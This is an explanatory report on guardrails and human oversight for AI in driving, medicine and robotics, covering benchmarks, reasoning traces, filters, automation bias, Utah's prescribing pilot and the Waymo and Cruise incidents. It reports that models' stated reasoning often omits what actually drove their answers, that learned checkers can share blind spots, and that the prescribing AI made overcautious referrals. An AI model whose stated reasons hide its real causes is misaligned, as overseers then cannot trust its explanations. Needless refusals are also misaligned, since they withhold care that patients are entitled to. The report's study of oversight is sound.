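A record that fails any test gets no score, so other strengths can't hide the failure, as in Chang and colleagues' stricter score. If the scores were simply averaged using the benchmark's own weights, an action that scored zero for permission but was otherwise perfect would get 0.80, which looks like a good result. Waiting, verifying a measurement and escalating to a person all count as correct actions when the evidence is poor. In one test case, for a distillation column, the model lacks the authority to act and has to escalate.

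This seems the right way to judge advice, but Misra and colleagues published ADMITBench in August 2026 without scores for any model. Their team wrote the benchmark's rules itself, for two types of plant. A pass means only that the action satisfied those rules, so the benchmark can approve advice that breaks a procedure the team left out.

### Are a model's stated reasons good evidence?

If an action fails a test, ADMITBench doesn't let a persuasive explanation make up for it, because an explanation can sound credible even when the action is unsafe. Some driving models now explain every decision. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion parameters, produces a planned path and a short explanation called a Chain-of-Causation trace. For the truck, it might write that it is slowing because a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane.

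NVIDIA recommends that developers use Alpamayo's reasoning traces to find difficult recordings, compare models and work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of path. It also uses the traces in safety validation. These uses are sensible because a developer can replay the recording and check, for example, whether a truck mentioned in the trace was there. Relying on the trace as a live safeguard is riskier, because the text would have to name whatever determined the path. Alpamayo calculates the path from its internal representation of the scene, which may contain much that the text leaves out.

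In NVIDIA's published results, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 on a driving-reasoning benchmark, compared with 0.502 for GPT-5.5. The benchmark compares the model's reasoning with reference answers, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the reasoning influenced the path.

To test whether a stated reason was the real cause, researchers have to change the supposed cause and check whether the model's behavior changes. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this in 2025 by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Those models are now old, and the questions weren't about driving, so the percentages don't apply to Alpamayo. But the results show that fluent reasoning can leave out the real cause. The equivalent test for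 a car would be to edit the truck out of a recording. If the model still slows down and gives some other reason, the truck probably wasn't why it slowed.

NVIDIA suggests a simpler check, which is to compare the path with the short labels Alpamayo can also output for its intended action, such as "yield" or "stop". If the label is "stop" and the path continues at full speed, something is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the path is safe, because a model that has failed to detect a truck will produce a label and path that match but both ignore it.

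### Learned filters and hard interlocks

A learned output filter is a second model that reads the first model's output and blocks whatever looks harmful. A hard interlock makes an action impossible while some condition holds. For example, a switch on the warehouse gate cuts the robot's power when anyone opens it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the basic trade-off between covering many situations with weak enforcement and covering a few with strong enforcement.

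| Limit | Effect on the warehouse robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Asks the model to avoid people | The model may not comply |
| Restricted output format | Allows only known actions | A valid action can still be dangerous |
| Learned filter | Blocks plans that look hazardous | Misses some hazards and blocks some harmless plans |
| Plan checker | Blocks plans that break a written rule | The rule or the facts may be wrong |
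| Interlock on the gate | Cuts the power when the gate opens | Covers only that gate |

In *SafeMind* (2025), a prompted language model checks the plans. One of the paper's example rules is that a robot must pour oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. An ordinary program can count those steps without error, so using a language model here adds a risk of error for no benefit. A language model is more useful for rules that nobody has managed to formalise, such as not frightening a patient.

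Chang and colleagues measured how well language models do this kind of checking. They gave models 1,000 pilot readbacks, in which the pilot repeats the controller's instruction, after inserting errors into 700 of them. GPT-4o mini underrated the danger in 459 cases, about two-thirds of the faulty readbacks. Three small models that the researchers trained for the task underrated 9% to 12%. Some of these mistakes rated a serious error only one level too low, but a filter that underrates about 10% of errors can't be the only safeguard against a collision.

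An interlock doesn't depend on how the model words its plan, and engineers can test its switch thousands of times. It suits the few worst outcomes, if a simple sensor can detect them. But the gate switch can't stop the robot from putting a leaking bottle of bleach next to someone's lunch. A filter might catch that, and so might SafeGate, if one of its templates covers the hazard. When SafeGate identifies a hazard that matches no template, it holds the command and prompts a person to write a new one.

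## Can a person serve as the safeguard?

Like SafeGate, some other guardrails pass their unsolved cases to a person. A driving system can ask the driver to take over, and a diagnostic model that abstains leaves the scan to a doctor. Each relies on the person to notice the problem, understand it and act in time.

"Human oversight" covers at least five jobs, and someone who is good at one may be hopeless at another.

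| Job | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise continuously | Seconds to react, after hours of nothing | A direct view of the situation | Doing the task by hand | To override at any moment |
| Take over on request | Enough warning to stop another activity and look around | What went wrong and what is nearby | Doing the task by hand, often at its hardest | Full control |
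| Approve each decision | Enough to judge the case itself | The evidence, including whatever the model lacked | Deciding without the model | To refuse without penalty |
| Read independently | As long as an ordinary reading | The original case, without the model's answer | Full professional competence | To hold up the decision by disagreeing |
| Audit afterwards | Days or weeks | Complete records and outcomes | Spotting patterns across cases | To change or stop the system |

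An audit comes too late for the first patient an error harms, but it can protect later patients. Remote staff who advise a stuck robotaxi do a version of the second job, usually with the advantage that the car has stopped.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed targets. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in equal steps, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, with 24 to catch each hour. Someone supervising a good automated car may wait weeks for its first dangerous mistake, and close attention seems less necessary with every uneventful week.

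On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported by Just Auto, the car was travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) when its radar and lidar first registered her, about six seconds before impact. She was then about 115 metres away, and a car with the brakes assumed in the first braking example could have stopped in 40 metres.

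The software in Uber's self-driving SUV could not consistently classify the woman the car hit as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it was not designed to account for jaywalkers, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres away. Uber had disabled emergency braking and relied on the operator to step in, but the system did not warn the operator while the car could still stop.

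The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road because she was "visually distracted throughout her trip by her personal cellphone", as Laing reported for *The Detroit News*. She had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes, so her inattention was not simply exhaustion after a long shift. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their growing complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

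The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's software drove. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash for the investigators, and its system avoided the collision in 17. Although Volvo was testing its own system, the results suggest that Uber had replaced a decent automatic safeguard with a worse human one.

A single crash doesn't prove that supervision always fails. Shorter shifts, a second crew member and cameras that track the operator's gaze all address what went wrong in Tempe. These measures help operators keep their eyes on the road, but an operator who is looking ahead may still assume that the car is about to brake.

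### Taking over on request

A driver who may look away from the road needs a warning before taking over from the automated system. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of these takeovers in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 81 metres in that time and needs another 75 to stop. The system therefore has to request a takeover at least 156 metres before a stopped truck, which it cannot do if its camera network never detects the truck.

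Average response times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when they felt ready, with no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. The slowest responses took more than 20 seconds, during which a car at the speed in the example would travel over 600 metres.

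People respond faster under time pressure, but not necessarily better. In an earlier simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning acted sooner than those given seven, but checked their mirrors less and braked more. A hand on the wheel is therefore a poor sign that the driver has understood the situation. A takeover request also needs a fallback, such as a controlled stop, in case the driver is asleep.

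### Decisions with no safe default

When a driver doesn't respond, the car can usually slow down. Medicine often has no equivalent fallback, because withholding treatment can harm a patient as much as giving the wrong one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), about an automated prescribing pilot, cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The figure is rough, but a reviewer who blocks a correct renewal of blood-pressure tablets clearly puts the patient at risk.

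A person with a veto can therefore make a good system worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it missed most of its advantage.

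The model has an advantage on written cases because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from such static tasks, not from consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information. In a real clinic, the doctor might notice something that the model never receives, which is the best argument for keeping a doctor involved.

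### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows bad advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

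*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
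| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose an AI suggests the wrong rating in one case out of 100. A reader who was right 80% of the time regardless of the AI's suggestion would reduce those errors to one in 500 cases. The inexperienced readers would reduce them only to one in 125, and the very experienced ones to about one in 180. Like a second network trained on the same images, these readers are more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong.

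The experiment may exaggerate the problem because it compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the drop could reflect the loss of useful help. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. Real products are wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but that isn't reassuring, since Mackworth's work suggests that people are worse at catching rare events.

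Training alone doesn't prevent automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had all had 20 hours of training in AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

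### The MASAI mammography trial

The best evidence for AI with human review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard procedure or to AI-supported screening.

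In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read most examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. Lund University explains that the software also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists decided whether to call each woman back.

The main question was whether this would cause screening to miss more cancers, so researchers counted interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after screening has failed to find them.

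| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier analyses of the trial found 29% more cancers detected at screening and 44% less reading work, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The reduced workload amounts to a little over one reading per woman instead of two.

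ecancer reports the interval result as a 12% reduction, which is too strong. The rates in HealthDay (2026) correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. With numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial did establish that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did so with far less work, which is a very good result for countries short of radiologists.

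But the trial used one AI product in one country, and some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. It also tested the whole arrangement at once, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks. Most importantly, a radiologist still read every scan. MASAI supports replacing a second human reader with AI for most women, but it did not test removing the remaining reader or measure how often that reader caught the software's mistakes.

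### When the backup gets out of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published evidence of this from four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on screen.

The study included only colonoscopies done without the AI, 795 from the three months before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

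This was not a randomised trial, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. The centres were doing many more examinations after the AI arrived, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Even so, a drop of about a fifth within months is worrying. It may not matter much while the AI is switched on, but it matters a great deal if a hospital's plan for an AI failure is to let the doctors carry on without it. Having doctors regularly work without the AI would be an obvious precaution, although it means withholding a useful tool from some patients.

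### Recording an opinion first

One protection against automation bias is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, did this with 50 doctors who judged a video of a patient with chest pain. When the doctors revised their answers after seeing a language model's advice, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one version of the patient and from 63% to 80% for the other. Answering first therefore didn't stop these doctors from accepting good advice. Because the advice was mostly good, the trial can't show whether answering first helps doctors reject bad advice.

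In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI's advice before or after recording a provisional opinion. Among the 19 veterinary radiologists in the study, those who recorded an opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Recording the opinion took no extra time overall.

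The method therefore makes the two opinions more independent, but it doesn't help the person decide which to trust. It needs a rule for disagreements, such as sending them to a third reader who doesn't know which opinion came from the machine. This can work for scans, which can wait a day, but not for a driver with three seconds to act.

Referral by risk or uncertainty, as in MASAI, saves much more work because people concentrate on the cases that the model flags. But the model's confident mistakes get the least scrutiny. If the software gives a low score to a scan of a patient with cancer, the radiologist who sees the score has a reason to hurry. Sending a random sample of low-scoring scans to two readers would at least show how often this happens.

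### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether an AI system can be given more independence in stages if its performance justifies it. Since January 2026, the health technology company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions there. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to 192 listed drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The system may not change doses or renew controlled drugs.

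Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine's label. The system compares the prescription with a national database of dispensing records, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it. Doctors then step back gradually:

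1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports instead that the company samples only 10% of cases in the second stage. If the state enforces this version, the check would be much weaker.

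After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Overall, 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one of the two doctors. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

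Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended about two renewals that neither doctor would approve without more information and referred about nine cases unnecessarily. This is encouraging, but the 97% figure is generous because a second doctor's review can only raise it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

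Agreement is less reassuring here because the reviewers judged each renewal on the same incomplete information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, neither the AI nor the doctor would know. In its memorandum, the state acknowledges that dispensing records lack test results and doctors' notes, which matter most for the long-term conditions the pilot covers. The state argues that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, which the memorandum gives as a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

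The office decided to encourage patients to share their health records but not require it. It argues that ordinary renewals are often no better, because a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. This is a fair comparison, and it challenges the assumption that a doctor's approval means careful thought. The office also proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list and requiring extra questions and doctor's visits for blood thinners.

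The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made and asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that renewals need clinical reassessment. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, which answers the objection only for the first stage.

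The later stages depend on whether the first 1,250 patients are enough. By the same calculation as for failure-free hours, 250 patients without a serious harm would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2%, and 1,250 with a rate of up to 0.24%. Sampling is an even weaker check, because if the system approved ten dangerous renewals in a month, a 5% sample would miss all ten 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them 35% of the time. The protocol names measures to track, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score the system must reach before it moves to the next stage.

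Staging still makes sense, as it does for driverless cars, but it works only if the task stays the same. In October 2026, Utah approved a system from another company, Nolla Health, to write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so Doctronic's record on renewals is little evidence of how well an AI system will write one. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, had already warned of this kind of "scope creep" in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

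### Protection or blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The term partly fits the Tempe operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber. She was clearly at fault for watching her phone, but Uber had chosen the software, disabled the braking and given one person a job that people do badly.

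Prescribing can produce a similar arrangement. Under the Utah agreement, a doctor can be the named prescriber for AI renewals without interacting with the patients, and the state won't discipline the doctor for that alone. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. Without these protections, a patient could have received a prescription in a doctor's name that nobody accepted responsibility for.

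Human review adds real protection when the reviewer has evidence that the model lacked, enough time to use it and the power to overrule the model. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer meets these conditions, as does a pharmacist who knows that the patient has just left hospital. A doctor who approves renewals at 20 seconds each from an AI-written summary adds little protection, as does a driver who gets a warning one second before a crash.

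An organisation can find out which kind of review it has by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with baggage scanners, which insert pictures of weapons into the images of ordinary bags. A hospital could do the same with AI recommendations, as long as it removes the planted errors before they reach a patient.

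## How have these guardrails worked in driverless cars?

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it needs other ways to catch its mistakes. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo publishes a lot about its crashes, and US law requires it to report safety defects, but nearly everything known about how its cars work internally comes from the company.

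### Waymo's learned driver and its checker

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large learned model followed by a separate check:

1. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and reports the objects around the car. It handles quick reactions.
2. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, it can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.
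3. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car.
4. A validation layer checks the path.

The networks pass each other long lists of learned numbers that nobody can read, but the model also outputs objects and a road graph, a map of the lanes and how they connect. Without these, a checker would have nothing readable to compare the path with.

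In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the validation layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. Unlike the small verified module in a Simplex system, a learned checker can probably apply traffic laws to messy scenes that no braking rule could cover, but engineers can't prove that it works, so they need separate evidence that it does.

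It is also unclear how independent the layer is from the model it checks. According to Waymo's earlier description, the network that generates the path also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so at least some of the layer's information seems to come from that model. If the layer relied on the model's list of objects, it would miss any object the model missed. The layer may have its own way of detecting obstacles, as Zoox says its collision checker does, but Waymo's descriptions don't mention one.

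During development, Waymo uses a learned "Critic" to find bad driving in its recordings and simulations. It argues that without a good Critic, the driving model would be "grading its own homework". But Waymo built the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three may share some blind spots. Complaints from riders and local people give the company a way to find errors that doesn't depend on that model.

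### NVIDIA and Mercedes

NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz run two complete sets of driving software, or stacks, in parallel in the Mercedes CLA. One is a learned end-to-end stack, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a driving path without separate hand-designed stages. The other is a classical stack. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that an evaluator lets the learned stack drive when it rates the situation as safe with high confidence, and otherwise switches to the classical stack.

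The classical stack is easier to analyse, but a lot depends on the evaluator. An evaluator that relied on the learned stack's own confidence would pass its confident mistakes, which are the ones a second stack is most needed to catch. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on its Alpamayo driving model without saying what they compare or how often they intervene. NVIDIA also runs a laboratory that inspects how partners have integrated its safety components and issues certificates. These inspections are useful for catching integration mistakes, but a customer might reasonably want a certificate from someone other than the supplier.

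The CLA launched with driver assistance rather than driverless operation, so the driver is still the final fallback. Its record will therefore provide little evidence of how well the two stacks would work without a driver to step in.

### The case for end-to-end driving

Waymo says it has tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies using the end-to-end approach. It adds that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with Waymo's long head start.

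Developers of these systems argue that dividing the job into perception, prediction and planning forces engineers to decide in advance what information each stage passes to the next, so details that don't fit the format are lost. A list of objects might contain "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" but leave out that she has just looked up from her phone and seen the car. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in 2025 that many driving decisions are also trade-offs that are hard to write as rules. For example, whether a car should drive through a large puddle or briefly use the oncoming lane depends on the puddle, the visibility and the traffic. Wayve argues that learned driving also transfers more easily to new cities because it doesn't need a detailed map of each one.

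End-to-end systems can also be at least partly readable. Tesla says its network can output objects and occupied space for engineers to inspect, and Waabi describes its system as interpretable and verifiable. The main disagreement is therefore about what should be able to stop the network. Engineers can use a list of detected objects to improve the model after a drive, but only a check that runs in the car can prevent a crash during the drive.

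Outsiders can't settle this argument, because they don't know how often any company's checker intervenes, how many of those interventions were necessary or how many bad paths it approved. Waymo's good crash record could be due to an excellent checker or to a driving model that rarely needs one. A company could find out which by replaying recorded drives in simulation with the checker switched off, and it could publish the results without revealing its software.

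### What a car does when it can't continue

When an automated vehicle can't continue driving normally, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop. It can respond in several ways, each of which works for some problems but makes others worse.

| Response | When it suits | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue in a degraded mode, such as at lower speed | One of several sensors is dirty | The fault may be worse than the car has detected |
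| Pull over | The car can still see and steer | Something may be in the way |
| Stop in the lane | The car can't trust its perception or steering | Other vehicles may hit it, and it may block an ambulance |
| Ask a remote assistant | The car is stationary or slow and the scene is ambiguous | It needs a connection, a free person and time |

Stopping is safest at low speed on a quiet street. On a freeway, a driver who comes up behind the stopped car may not have enough room to brake. A car that has lost its cameras may still have to stop there, even though this creates the same hazard as a broken-down truck.

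When a Waymo car sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, a remote assistant answers or suggests a route. The car remains in control and can reject the suggestion. This avoids the danger of a person driving remotely over a mobile connection that might drop, but it also means the assistant can't prevent an imminent crash.

### The Cruise pedestrian case

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph.

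According to Cruise's recall filing the next month, which covered 950 cars, the car moved after the crash because its software had classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and was programmed to respond by getting out of traffic. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after such a crash. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track her as a person.

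The pull-over was a fallback, and it caused injuries that standing still would have avoided. The proof for a Simplex system assumes that the backup is safe in the state where it takes over, and in this case the backup wasn't safe. Pulling over is reasonable after a scraped door, but engineers had to consider that the car might have misidentified what it hit. When a car can't determine what is around and beneath it after an impact, it should stay still until a person has checked.

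The case also shows that company reports can be incomplete. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding information about the incident. Cruise later paid US federal penalties because its early reports left out the dragging.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service.

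According to Waymo, its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. But they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm it was safe to go. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

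A calculation shows why the queue grew so long. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars that each send one question an hour, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. Ten assistants can answer 1,200 questions an hour, so they normally keep up. If all the cars send their questions at the same moment, the last one waits 50 minutes for its answer.

The city-wide power cut was a common-cause failure of the fallback, remote assistance. Remote assistance works well when cars get stuck for separate reasons, but a company that plans its staffing around an average day will have too few people when one event affects every car. An earthquake could be worse because it might also disrupt the mobile network. Operators should test how their cars behave when no assistant is available, and should not count a request for help as a completed fallback until somebody has answered it.

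### Waymo's crash record

*Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the company's figure for the most serious crashes as a 95% reduction.

Waymo counts every crash in which someone reported an injury, including those where another driver hit a Waymo car, and divides the total by the miles its cars drove. It compares this rate with one calculated from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive. This is much fairer than a comparison with the whole country, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than rural roads.

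Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the human crash rate upward, because US regulators estimate that about 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. The adjustment is sensible but favours Waymo, so it is worth checking how much the comparison with human drivers depends on it and on other possible errors.

| If Waymo's estimate of the human injury-crash rate is | Waymo's cars have |
|---|---|
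| Correct | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Too high because of the adjustment for unreported crashes | 74% fewer |
| Twice the true rate | 64% fewer |
| 5.6 times the true rate | The same number |

An error large enough to cancel the whole advantage seems very unlikely. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo's researchers, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. That study wasn't fully independent, but it used insurance claims instead of police reports, so it avoids some of the same problems.

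Waymo's 82% advantage over the average human driver could be smaller against a sober professional in a new car. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking, whereas Waymo runs new, well-maintained vehicles. Outsiders can check the crash reports that operators must send to regulators, but they rely largely on Waymo for the mileage.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, makes two further objections. The first is that there are too few miles to compare deaths. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, too few to measure a difference unless it is very large. Even a record with no deaths would barely be enough, and Waymo's record isn't free of them. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver killed someone by crashing into a line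 of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but the calculation has to include every death, regardless of fault.

Koopman also objects that a good average doesn't excuse particular dangerous behaviour. A human driver who repeatedly passed stopped school buses would be in trouble even after years without a crash. This seems right, and it matters for guardrails because an average can hide a fault that affects a small group, such as road workers or schoolchildren.

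The record also covers the whole system, so it can't show which guardrail prevented which crash. One case gives a rough idea of how much quick braking can help. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. A car has about an eighth as much kinetic energy at 6 mph as at 17. Two US safety agencies opened investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Their findings will be better evidence than the company's account.

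### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, so it has a much shorter record on freeways than on city streets. Within six months, its cars were driving into roadworks.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo to the US road-safety regulator, describes Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered active roadworks. In the filing, Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

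Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. New software made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo also allowed remote assistants to do more when a car entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

It wasn't enough. Rivers reports that the documents for the next recall list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

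Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that highway patrol cars in California sometimes weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back from an accident or debris. Human drivers who have never seen this usually stay behind the police. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder to get past before an officer blocked it.

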